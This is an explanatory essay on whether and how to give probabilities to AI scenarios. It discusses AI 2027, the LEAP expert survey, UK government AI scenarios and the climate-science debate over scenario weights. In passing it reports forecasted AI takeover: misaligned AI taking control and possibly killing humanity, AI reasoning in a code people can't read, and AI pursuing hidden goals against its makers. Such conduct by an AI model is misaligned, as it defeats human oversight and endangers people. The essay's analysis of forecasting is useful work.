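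Which steps fail matters more than how many. Suppose that only three of the ten steps affect the kind of world that results, and that each has an 80% chance given the steps before it. The chance that all three happen is about 51%, almost five times the chance of the full path. Other routes could lead to the same kind of world, which would raise the 51%. But if one of the three steps fails, the result is a different kind of world, even if the other nine steps happen.

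The race ending has both kinds of step. On AXRP, Lifland called the biological weapon a mechanism the team had included to be specific. He thought people would already have lost control by the end of 2027, because misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals their makers didn't intend, would be running everything. He also had no firm view on why the systems then wait more than two years to strike. Replacing the weapon or moving the date would leave the outcome much the same. Whether everyone dies matters more to the outcome, and Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. A future in which AI takes control and people survive therefore matches the story under some reasonable definitions but not others.

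Anyone giving *AI 2027* a weight must first choose such boundaries. The region could be "superhuman AI by the end of 2027", which fails if everything happens as described but three years late. It could be "superintelligence within about a year of AI that does all programming", whatever the year. Lifland's median for that gap is two years, so he would give this region less than 50%. Or it could be "misaligned AI takes control by 2030". The three regions overlap, and none is obviously the one the story represents.

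The choice of which outcomes count as the scenario also has to come before the events. If a defender calls each failed step a detail only after it fails, the set of outcomes that count expands to include whatever happens, and its probability approaches 100%. The multiplication argument then deserves more credit than it got at the start, because it at least concerns a claim that could turn out false.

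### Choosing the likeliest next step every time

A low probability would be less of a problem if the story were typical of what might happen. But always choosing the most likely next development produces a very untypical story, even though it is one way to aim for a typical one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did write their story in order, finishing one period before starting the next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again.

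One reader of *AI 2027* gave the example of a computer that colours each pixel of a picture at random, with a 51% chance of black and a 49% chance of white. The most likely single picture is completely black, because black is the more likely colour for every pixel. But a picture with 10,000 pixels will have about 4,900 white ones, and almost certainly between 4,700 and 5,100, so practically none of the pictures the computer produces will look like the all-black one.

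A story about AI that follows the most likely course at every step will leave out surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who asks each month whether it happens will answer "probably not" every time, so the event never occurs in the story. But the chance that it happens at least once in the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. For this reason, Lifland called a list of the most likely thing at each point "degenerate". The team tried to avoid writing too normal a future, and he thought afterwards that they probably hadn't gone far enough. He also saw why they had held back, since any particular wild event would have been very unlikely and easy for critics to attack.

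Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can even miss the most likely path. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government leaves its AI companies alone, after which three outcomes are equally likely, and a 40% chance that it merges them, after which one outcome is 90% likely. A writer who picks the likelier first step will have the government leave the companies alone, and any path from there has a 20% chance. The most likely path through the merger has a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9).

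When readers asked whether the story was the team's mode, Lifland replied that the word has no fixed meaning for most of the story's events, because the most likely option depends on how the options are grouped. Suppose, for example, that a future AI system has a 30% chance of having the goals its makers intended and a 10% chance of having each of seven different unintended goals. The intended goals are the most likely of the eight options, but if the seven unintended goals are grouped into one option, that option is more likely, at 70% to 30%, even though the underlying beliefs are the same. The team thought unintended goals were more likely in a story like this one, so they decided that first and then chose a leading candidate among the specific goals.

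Inventions raise the same difficulty. Any particular breakthrough is unlikely in any particular month, so a writer who considered each one separately, month by month, would never include one. But the writer may well expect *some* breakthrough before AI can do all programming, and then has to pick one. *AI 2027* includes a way for AI systems to reason in a code that people can't read. Its writers could include this because they expected some advance of that kind, even if they didn't think this one was more likely than not by the date they gave.

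Lifland has described the story as a mixture of what felt most likely at each point and adjustments to make the whole look like a plausible course of events. It is therefore neither the mode of its writers' beliefs nor a random draw from them. This is a sensible way to write a scenario, but it doesn't produce a probability. Two careful teams with the same beliefs could sort the options differently and write quite different best guesses.

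### Why a sum of likely dates comes out too early

Dates have a natural order, so their mode is easier to define, but adding up the most likely durations of several steps still gives a misleading total. Suppose five steps must happen one after another before AI reaches some level, and the length of each follows a **lognormal distribution**, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. This distribution has no values below zero and a long right tail. If each step has a median of 1.5 years and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.6, about two thirds of the probability for each step lies between 0.8 and 2.7 years.

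The mode of a lognormal distribution is below its median:

mode = median × e^(−sigma²) = 1.5 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 1.05 years

A writer who gives every step its most likely length will therefore write a story that takes 5 × 1.05 years, or about 5.2. We can estimate the median total by drawing the five lengths at random many thousands of times and adding them up. If the steps are independent, the median is about 8.6 years, and the chance of finishing within 5.2 years is only about 4%.

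The gap arises because a step can run late by more than it can finish early. A step that usually takes a year and a half can finish at most a year and a half early, but it can easily run three years late. With five steps, at least one long delay is fairly likely, but the story doesn't include any.

Using the median for each step reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The five medians add up to 7.5 years, more than a year short of the median total, and the chance of finishing within 7.5 years is about 32%. The AI Futures Project warns of the same effect in its own forecasting model, where the date produced by setting every input to its median can differ considerably from the median of the simulations. Several of the newspapers had reported the date based on median inputs.

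The five steps may not be independent. If they all took the same time as each other, the total would be five times one step. Its median would be 7.5 years and its mode 5.2, and the chance of finishing within 5.2 years would rise to 27%. Lifland thinks fast progress in one stage goes with fast progress in the next, which would put the real case between full independence and this extreme. In both of those cases, a story in which every step takes its modal time finishes before the median.

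Lifland's own forecasts show the effect in the other direction. On AXRP he gave a median of about 2032 for AI that can do all the programming in AI research and 2035 for AGI. These dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones is about 1.25 years. Subtracting the median dates doesn't give that figure because the gap and the date of the first milestone both have long tails, which together push the median for AGI well past 2033.

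Even for a single step, the mode depends on how one divides time. If every period is a month long, the most likely one is about 1.05 years from the start. If each period is 10% longer than the one before, which suits someone who thinks in terms of "twice as long" or "half as long", the most likely period is around the median, 1.5 years. Lifland's remark about sorting the options applies to dates too, although for AGI most people count in calendar years and the convention seldom causes trouble.

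### The dispute over the modal year

*AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's overall median in early 2024, which was 2027, rather than from adding up modes. When that median moved later, the date stayed because shifting the events by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland has also said that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise among the authors, and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to go along with.

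A critic in a later forum discussion thought it a little disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year. The medians at publication were 2028 and 2031, so he would have expected a story set in 2029 or 2030. He thought that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, many members of the public would conclude that the forecasters were wrong and stop listening to the warning. He also thought a story set a few years later would have sounded almost as startling and stayed relevant for longer.

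Lifland saw nothing wrong with using the mode as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. He conceded that pushing for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's would have been reasonable. Another participant defended early dates by arguing that a serious danger that might come sooner than people expect deserves a warning, even if it will probably come later.

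Alexander describes the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario. That would put it at about the 20th percentile of arrival dates, which passes the first part of Lifland's test. But the test has to be applied to the date of the final event. In the five-step example, the mode of each step is at the 27th percentile for that step and passes comfortably, while the sum of the modes is at about the 4th percentile of the total and fails.

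The *AI 2027* team disclosed the difference between mode and median on the day of publication, but only in a footnote and a blog post. The year was in the title, and readers who saw nothing else could hardly have guessed that it was the mode. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the title helped fix attention on 2027 more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year.

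The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, raised a more basic objection. He accepted that authors may describe a narrow slice of the possible futures if they say so, but he questioned the evidence that this slice deserved special attention. He examined the model behind the team's forecast of when AI would be able to do all programming and argued that its structure had little support. To show how little the data narrow down the answer, he drew six curves that could all be defended as fitting past progress. One reached that level within about a year and another never did. If the shape of the curve is this uncertain, so is the most likely year, and the choice of 2027 mainly reflects which curve the team preferred. He worried that a gripping story with technical appendices would lead people to base major decisions on a model too weak to support them.

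Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which led the team to change the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of work. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. He and Kokotajlo maintained that AI able to do all programming by 2027 remained a serious possibility. That claim requires only a moderate probability for early dates, so it can hold even if the most likely date is quite uncertain. It would have supported a story set in 2028 or 2029 nearly as well.

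## What the slow, moderate and rapid percentages measured

*AI 2027* gave no percentage for its scenario, so readers had to supply their own. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) published percentages for its three scenarios, but for about three weeks its organisers described them as answers to a different question from the one they had asked.

LEAP is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Since June 2025 the institute has sent its panel five or six questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the first three rounds, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also questioned 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding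 record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public. The scenario question was part of the first round, held in the summer of 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

### The scenarios and the question

The scenarios describe what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses them that way. A system counts as able to do a task if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time. The table gives part of the full descriptions, which are more than two pages long.

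| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
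| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Good enough for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Murphy and colleagues asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The percentages are therefore predicted vote shares. The institute plans to hold the vote in December 2030, asking the panel which scenario best matches AI's capabilities.

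The result will depend partly on who votes. The institute told respondents that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people in industry and 10% economists. If the panel has changed a great deal by 2030, or no longer exists, the institute will recruit another with the same proportions. A respondent therefore has to predict how this mix of professions will vote, and many of the voters may never have answered the original question.

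One instruction suggested a different task. The institute acknowledged that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and asked respondents to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views". Anyone who followed that instruction would have given a personal opinion about AI without thinking about the panel.

### How a share of votes became a chance

The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress. In the report of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. That wording treats a share of votes as the probability that a scenario will be the best match. In a later passage comparing experts with the public, they also left out "most closely" and wrote of the chance each group gave to the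 rapid scenario. The institute did the same in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote the critical forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed the problem. titotal, the blogger who had criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, took up her point and discussed it with the institute. In a post of December 2025 he separated three questions:

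- Will AI progress be rapid?
- Will "rapid" be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Respondents were asked the question about the share. The report's main text, however, presented the 23% as an answer to the question about AI progress, and one of its footnotes described something closer to the question about the most common answer.

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If progress isn't rapid, she still sees a 20% chance that the panel will mistakenly choose it. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then

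0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

More than two fifths of that 36% comes from futures in which she believes the panel would be wrong. The effect occurs even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of error in either direction, the figure is still 28%, because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid, so the panel is more likely to mistake slower progress for rapid progress than the reverse. For an expert who gave rapid progress an 80% chance, the same error rates would lower the figure to 74%.

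### The best answer depends on the scoring

An expert predicting a vote share has to choose one number even if she expects two very different results. titotal reuses his percentages as shares of the panel, with 90% choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% choosing it if not. On these assumptions, "rapid" can win the vote only if progress is rapid, since a scenario with 20% of the votes must lose to at least one of the other two. The expert therefore gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning, but this doesn't determine which share she should predict.

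If the institute scores her by **squared error**, the penalty is the square of the gap between her answer and the actual share. For an answer of a per cent, the penalty she should expect is

0.23 × (90 − a)² + 0.77 × (20 − a)²

Her expected squared error is smallest when her answer, a, is the weighted average of the two results, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36.1%. **Absolute error** is the size of the gap without squaring, and the answer that minimizes its expected value is 20%. If she raises her answer from 20% to 21%, she has a 23% chance of being one point closer and a 77% chance of being one point further away, so her expected error increases.

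| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36.1% | 868 | 24.8 |

Her actual belief about AI, 23%, isn't the best answer under either rule. Murphy and colleagues state that LEAP scores single estimates of a quantity by squared error, and titotal confirms that this applies here. To get the best score, a respondent with these beliefs should therefore have answered 36%.

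titotal also works the example for a panel of 57 people, but his head counts don't quite match his percentages. He has 49 people choose "rapid" in one case and 13 in the other, which is 86% and 23% of the panel. Those counts would make the best answers about 21 people under squared error and 13 under absolute error, whereas he gives 20 and 11. With shares of 90% and 20%, about 51 or 11 people choose "rapid", and the best answers are about 21 people (36%) and 11 people (20%). The slip doesn't affect his argument.

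The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle of Bouchard's. She imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. They would almost all agree, so the result would be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard thought that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, and she couldn't see how to recover a probability from that answer. She is right if forecasts are scored by absolute error. Under squared error, the best answer is 51%, which equals the probability of an eruption because the volcanologists will be unanimous. In LEAP's case the best answer need not equal the probability of a scenario, because nobody expects the panel to be unanimous about whether progress has been moderate or rapid.

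### Working back from the 23%

Anyone who wants to know what the experts believed about AI has to run the calculation in reverse. If h is the share of the panel that will say "rapid" when progress is rapid, and f is the share that will say so when it isn't, a predicted vote share s implies a belief of

p = (s − f) / (h − f)

The published 23% is consistent with quite different beliefs, depending on how well a respondent expects the panel to judge. The values of h and f below are made up.

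| Share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid (h) | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't (f) | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The institute didn't ask for h or f, so nobody can tell from the survey's results which of these rows is correct. titotal would have asked respondents directly for the chance of each scenario, and then asked what share of the panel would agree with them if that scenario came about. The answers to the first question would show what experts think about AI, and the institute could still score the predictions about the panel.

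The differences between groups are also hard to interpret. The average answer for "rapid" was 14% among superforecasters, 23% among experts and 26% among the public. Murphy and colleagues called this one of the few cases in which the public expected faster progress than experts. But all three groups were predicting the votes of the same expert panel, and someone with little idea how experts will vote might reasonably put about a third on each scenario. The public's higher figure may therefore reflect uncertainty about the experts' votes rather than an expectation of faster AI progress.

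### Which question respondents answered

The calculation assumes that respondents understood the question, but there is good reason to doubt that all of them did. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages, and titotal points out that nothing at the end reminds respondents what to estimate. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had cited the result to Bouchard as a reason to take rapid progress more seriously. In the discussion under her post, he then admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. He largely withdrew his argument and took his mistake as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

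The respondents' written explanations also suggest that some gave their own probabilities instead of predicting how panelists would vote. Murphy and colleagues print eight longer examples for this question, and none mentions the vote. One respondent writes that the rapid scenario essentially describes AGI and that 2030 is their median date for it. Another gives AGI about a 35% chance by the end of 2030. This evidence is not conclusive, because a careful respondent might think about AI first and the panel afterwards, and the institute chose which examples to print. Still, the 23% is probably an average of answers to more than one question.

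### The dropped "best match" and the slow scenario

Bouchard had two further objections, which would apply even if the survey had asked for probabilities. The first was that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it presented the results. Its announcement gave a 23% chance to a future in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. But a panelist in 2030 could choose "rapid" for a world without either, as long as the moderate scenario seemed a worse match. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, agreed that the qualification was necessary and promised to add it.

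Her main objection was that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. In a comment on titotal's post, she put the chance that AI would have the abilities described in that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. She pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although their question sets some conditions that the LEAP scenario doesn't. Bouchard would have had AI stagnate or improve only modestly in the slowest scenario. She feared that respondents who saw so much progress labelled "slow" would take it as the minimum and adjust their answers upwards.

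Other people read the same description very differently. Murphy replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. In one passage of the report, he and his colleagues summarise the scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with its description of robots that load dishwashers.

Murphy defended using only three scenarios because a fuller set would make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. He added that the "best matching" wording already covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that other LEAP questions deal better with extremes. This answers the complaint that the scenarios leave some futures out. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so its 28% includes stagnation and can't be the probability that everything in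 its description happens.

It doesn't address the worry about the effect on respondents. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that respondents apparently didn't see the slow scenario as a high bar, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard replied that the answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. She is right, but for the same reason she can't show that the list distorted the answers.

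### The institute's defence and the correction

The institute asked about votes because it wants to find out whose forecasts are accurate, and in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true. A vote produces a definite result to score forecasts against. titotal accepted this as a reason to include some such questions, but he thought the experts' own opinions were worth having even if nobody could score them.

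Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who co-wrote the report, gave another reason. He imagined a stubborn man, Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he may still predict correctly what his peers will say, and the institute can reward him for that. titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his peers. Someone who predicts that half the panel will say "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or may think the panelists will answer at random.

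Murphy also argued that the results could be read as probabilities once the words "best matching" were restored, because a large group's judgement is a good guide to the truth. That argument supports the panel's most common answer more strongly than it supports the share each scenario receives, which also depends on how many panelists disagree with the majority.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the forum announcement. The revised text keeps the 23% figure but now matches the question, saying that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to call the state of AI closest to the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the issue had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that his criticism didn't undermine the rest of the survey, since it concerned one question out of 18. But he thought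 this question came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world soon, and he expected people to quote the figure on its own. He also thought the damage to the question was permanent, because correcting the report can't show what respondents thought they were answering.

### The economists' survey of 2026

Karger and other colleagues used the same three scenarios in a survey published in 2026. It covered economists, people working in the AI industry and AI policy, superforecasters and the general public. The table compares two of these groups with LEAP's experts. The moderate figures for LEAP's experts and the superforecasters are 100% minus the slow and rapid figures.

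| Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, first round | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, 2026 survey | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 survey | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

The percentages would add up to 100% whether they were best-match probabilities or vote shares, but the survey's design makes best-match probabilities more likely. Karger and his colleagues also asked for forecasts of economic growth assuming each scenario had come about. An economist can work out how rapid AI progress would affect growth, but she could infer little about the economy from knowing that 14% of a panel had voted for "rapid". If the percentages are best-match probabilities, the economists' 14.0% includes futures that fall well short of the rapid scenario's description.

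Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between LEAP's economists and its other experts, so the gap between 23% and 14.0% may not mean that economists expect slower progress. The same person could give both figures if one is a vote share and the other a probability. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress is 14% likely. She expects 75% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 14.5% to say so if it doesn't. Her predicted vote share is 0.14 × 75 + 0.86 × 14.5, or about 23%.

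The superforecasters' figure changed much less, from 14% in LEAP to 12.6% in the later survey. They may have expected very few panelists to choose "rapid" by mistake, or they may have answered LEAP's question as though it asked for their own probabilities. Their views could also have changed between the surveys, so the two figures can't show how much the wording mattered.

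## Deciding whether to use weights, and choosing the scenarios

LEAP's organisers presented their percentages as answers to a question they hadn't asked. Other publishers of AI scenarios avoid this mistake by giving no percentages. Whether that is wise depends on what the scenarios are for and how they are written, since many published sets couldn't be given weights.

### Publishers that leave the weights out

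The Government Office for Science wrote its five scenarios for 2030 to test policies and to make officials question their assumptions. An improbable scenario can serve both purposes as well as a probable one, so the office had little need for likelihoods. Weights would also have been hard to interpret. The scenarios overlap, so it would be unclear what a 20% weight on Slow Burn, the mildest of the five, was a share of.

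Korinek and colleagues, writing for an institute of the AI company Anthropic, "attach no probabilities" to their scenarios for a different reason. They want to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and they are hard to compare because many rest on different frameworks. The paper uses a single model to turn assumptions about AI, such as how many tasks it affects and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them, into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Comparability is a good reason to leave out probabilities, because a model can show what follows from an assumption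 without anyone deciding whether the assumption is true.

Readers may still infer a weight when none is given. The same paper reports a survey that asked 10,980 American adults when they expected AI to manage each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. When the economists put the median answers into their model, the results came close to the substantial scenario. A newspaper could easily report that the public thinks this scenario is the most likely, although the survey didn't ask how likely any scenario was and the answers varied widely.

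### The dispute over probabilities in climate science

Climate scientists argued about the same choice in 2001. The IPCC had commissioned 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, whose writers held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*). From these scenarios, the IPCC projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C over the century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, and the IPCC couldn't tell readers whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one.

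Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that society must assess how likely warming is before it can combat it. If experts give no probabilities, he reasoned, the people who use the scenarios will pick whichever one they like or treat all of them as equally likely. He added that experts would assign probabilities better, because they have established techniques for controlling the known biases in human judgement. If both claims are true, experts who refuse to give probabilities only leave the task to less qualified people.

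Others soon tried to supply the missing figures. Reilly and colleagues put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C, and Wigley and Raper, using different methods, put it at 1.7 to 4.9°C. Both ranges exclude 5.8°C. This fits the IPCC's later remark that some combinations behind high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, look less likely than others.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied to Schneider two months later in the same journal that scientists should research all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. They argued that carbon dioxide emissions in 2080 depend on population, technology and policy, which in turn depend on choices that societies have yet to make. Experts also disagree about which models describe these processes, what numbers to put into them and how the parts interact.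 Percentages drawn from the experts may therefore misrepresent the uncertainty. In 2002 Grubler and other colleagues added that the IPCC report's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the panel's review.

Schneider's claim about how readers behave and Grubler and Nakicenovic's claim about how little experts know could both be true. The two sides disagree about whether a poorly founded probability from an expert does more harm than the one a reader would otherwise make up. Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, thought it could. They feared that decision-makers would treat any published distribution as a true measure of what is likely, and would believe the experts whose figures suited their own values. Asking experts for probabilities would then not keep politics out, because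 politicians could choose among the experts.

They proposed starting with the policies instead. An analyst uses a computer to generate many plausible futures, finds those in which a policy performs badly, and looks for a cheap way to protect against them. She then asks how likely the remaining bad cases would have to be to justify a different policy. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion and saves £5 billion if AI displaces a large part of the workforce, and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth having if the chance of mass displacement is above 20%. Two officials who put that chance at 30% and 70% can both support it without settling their disagreement.

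Its proponents admit that this method is also partly subjective, because somebody must choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. They also thought ordinary probabilities were probably more useful where science can set firm limits to a problem, or where there are few ways to guard against several dangers at once. A shortage of money makes it harder to guard against several dangers. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* argues that planners with limited resources would benefit from probabilities for climate scenarios, and estimates them by comparing each scenario's emissions with the results of a separate set of probabilistic simulations.

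The dispute is still open. A letter to *Nature*, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), again advised planners to look for responses common to many scenarios, because the need to agree on probabilities can itself cause delay. But in 2025 the EDHEC Climate Institute published *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*.

Dessai and Hulme took a position in between, which the IPCC summarises. They argued that one specific scenario has an infinitesimal probability, but that people can judge it more or less likely than another if each represents a cluster of very similar futures. This removes one objection to weights, but people might still judge the likelihoods badly.

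### What carries over to AI

Schneider's claim about readers applies fully to AI. In the British report's five scenarios, AI progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader with no better basis for weighting them might give each 20%. That would put 40% on slower progress and only 20% on take-off, entirely because of how many scenarios the office chose to write about each.

The objection from social choices is weaker for AI scenarios that end in 2030. The climate scenarios ran for a century, while the British report looks less than five years ahead, and people can soon check the forecasts. But even over this shorter period, experts disagree about the basic shape of AI progress, as titotal's six curves illustrated, so forecasters should expect any weights they give to be rough.

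Whether to give a decision a probability also depends on who makes it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, separates the decisions of the people who will use a scenario from everyone else's. To the user, a decision she can't influence is no different from a drought or a discovery. A British minister can reasonably put a probability on the United States and China agreeing to limit AI, but she shouldn't put one on her own bill and then use the result to decide whether to introduce it. The report describes this mistake in climate policy. Officials contradict themselves if they leave out high-emission futures because they assume strict controls, and then conclude from the remaining mild futures that strict controls are unnecessary.

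For a workshop in which officials test a plan against each scenario, weights add little and may stop people from taking the unlikely scenarios seriously. Weights are worth assigning when someone has to divide a limited budget among risks or calculate an average across the scenarios. A publisher that leaves them out should at least warn readers that the scenarios are not equally likely.

### Making a set that can take weights

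The three trajectories behind the British scenarios are a good starting point for a weighted set, but they need revision. In the Government Office for Science's wording, AI in 2030 either outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of these tasks and outperforms them in certain domains, or outperforms expert humans at virtually all of these tasks.

The first thing to settle is the date by which the scenarios will be judged. "By 2030" can mean the start or the end of that year, and in the two most disruptive scenarios AI reaches its full abilities only from 2029 onwards, so a year's difference could decide which trajectory came true. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have no common date. Its Plateau scenario, in which progress stalls, ends in 2029, while one ending of its Take-off scenario runs to 2196. If AI stalled until 2029 and then improved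 very fast, the world might match Plateau on one date and something closer to Take-off a few years later.

The variable has to be something people will be able to measure. Korinek and colleagues describe their economic scenarios mainly by how far GDP exceeds what it would have been without AI, and nobody in 2030 will be able to observe the economy without AI. Their figure for annual growth, which reaches 15% in the extreme scenario, would be easier to check. For the British trajectories, the publisher could print a list of 100 cognitive tasks and count how many the best AI system on sale to the public on 31 December 2030 does at least as well as a typical professional.

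The scenarios also need clear boundaries. As worded, the first two British trajectories overlap. A system that outperforms people at 20% of tasks and equals them at another 60% fits both, because it outperforms them at a minority of tasks, as in the first trajectory, and matches them at most tasks, as in the second. With the list of 100 tasks, the publisher could define slow progress as fewer than 50, continued progress as 50 to 94 and take-off as 95 or more, so that every possible count belongs to exactly one scenario. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they are clear to any forecaster.

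If the publisher would rather keep the stories and ask which one the future most resembles, it needs a **matching rule** instead, one that specifies which features count towards resemblance and how much each counts. The rule for the economic scenarios could use GDP growth alone. Stories with many features need a longer rule, and the publisher should test it by inventing a dozen futures that are hard to classify and having two people match them to the stories separately. The rule needs more work if they match the same future to different stories or can't match it to any.

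The scenarios at either end must also cover all the more extreme outcomes. The British report scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on several features, and even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. None of the report's descriptions therefore fits a future in which AI stops improving, though "fewer than 50 tasks" would include it. Bouchard makes a similar complaint about LEAP's slow scenario. At the other end, "95 or more" covers both AI that only just qualifies and AI far beyond any human expert. A ministry that needs to tell these apart should split the category before asking for weights, though the split can itself change people's answers.

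A set may also need a **residual scenario**, an "anything else" option for futures that no description covers. A set doesn't need one if it divides a number that is certain to be published into three ranges, or if a best-match rule assigns every future to a scenario. But if the company that runs the test closes in 2029, there will be no number, so the publisher should add an option for that or name a substitute. Detailed stories with fixed boundaries nearly always need a residual scenario because there are large gaps between them. If the residual scenario gets a high weight, the publisher has probably left out a future that people consider important.

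### When one story answers several questions

Boundaries are much easier to draw for one feature than for a story that combines several. In the British Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, job losses are widespread, the United States controls access to the best systems, and those systems have hidden goals that they pursue against their makers' wishes. Someone may well expect the first and doubt the rest.

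None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios describes a world in which AI reaches the Take-Off level of ability but few people lose their jobs, because laws, habits and the cost of computing keep firms from using it fully. Take-Off has equally capable AI but a different labour market. Augmented Growth, in which many new jobs appear, has a roughly similar labour market, but its AI is weaker and firms use it widely. The Office acknowledges that such a world is possible. It lists as a limitation that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use, and notes that high capability with low use could also mean fewer displaced workers.

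The gaps come from how the office chose its scenarios. For its first set, drawn up in 2023, it took five uncertain features and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded 19 as implausible or inconsistent. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they thought most diverse and informative. This process left out eight combinations that the office had judged coherent, as well as all the intermediate outcomes. If someone gave the final five scenarios weights adding up to 100%, those weights would have to include the probability of all the missing futures.

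A best-match question would force each missing future into one of the five scenarios, but which one can depend on a small detail of the matching rule. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of that first set, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on five features. The table compares those scores with the scores for an invented future in which a few companies control highly capable, fairly safe AI that hardly anyone uses. One column adds up the gaps between the scores. The other squares each gap before adding, which penalises one large gap more than several small ones.

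| | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented future | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | | |
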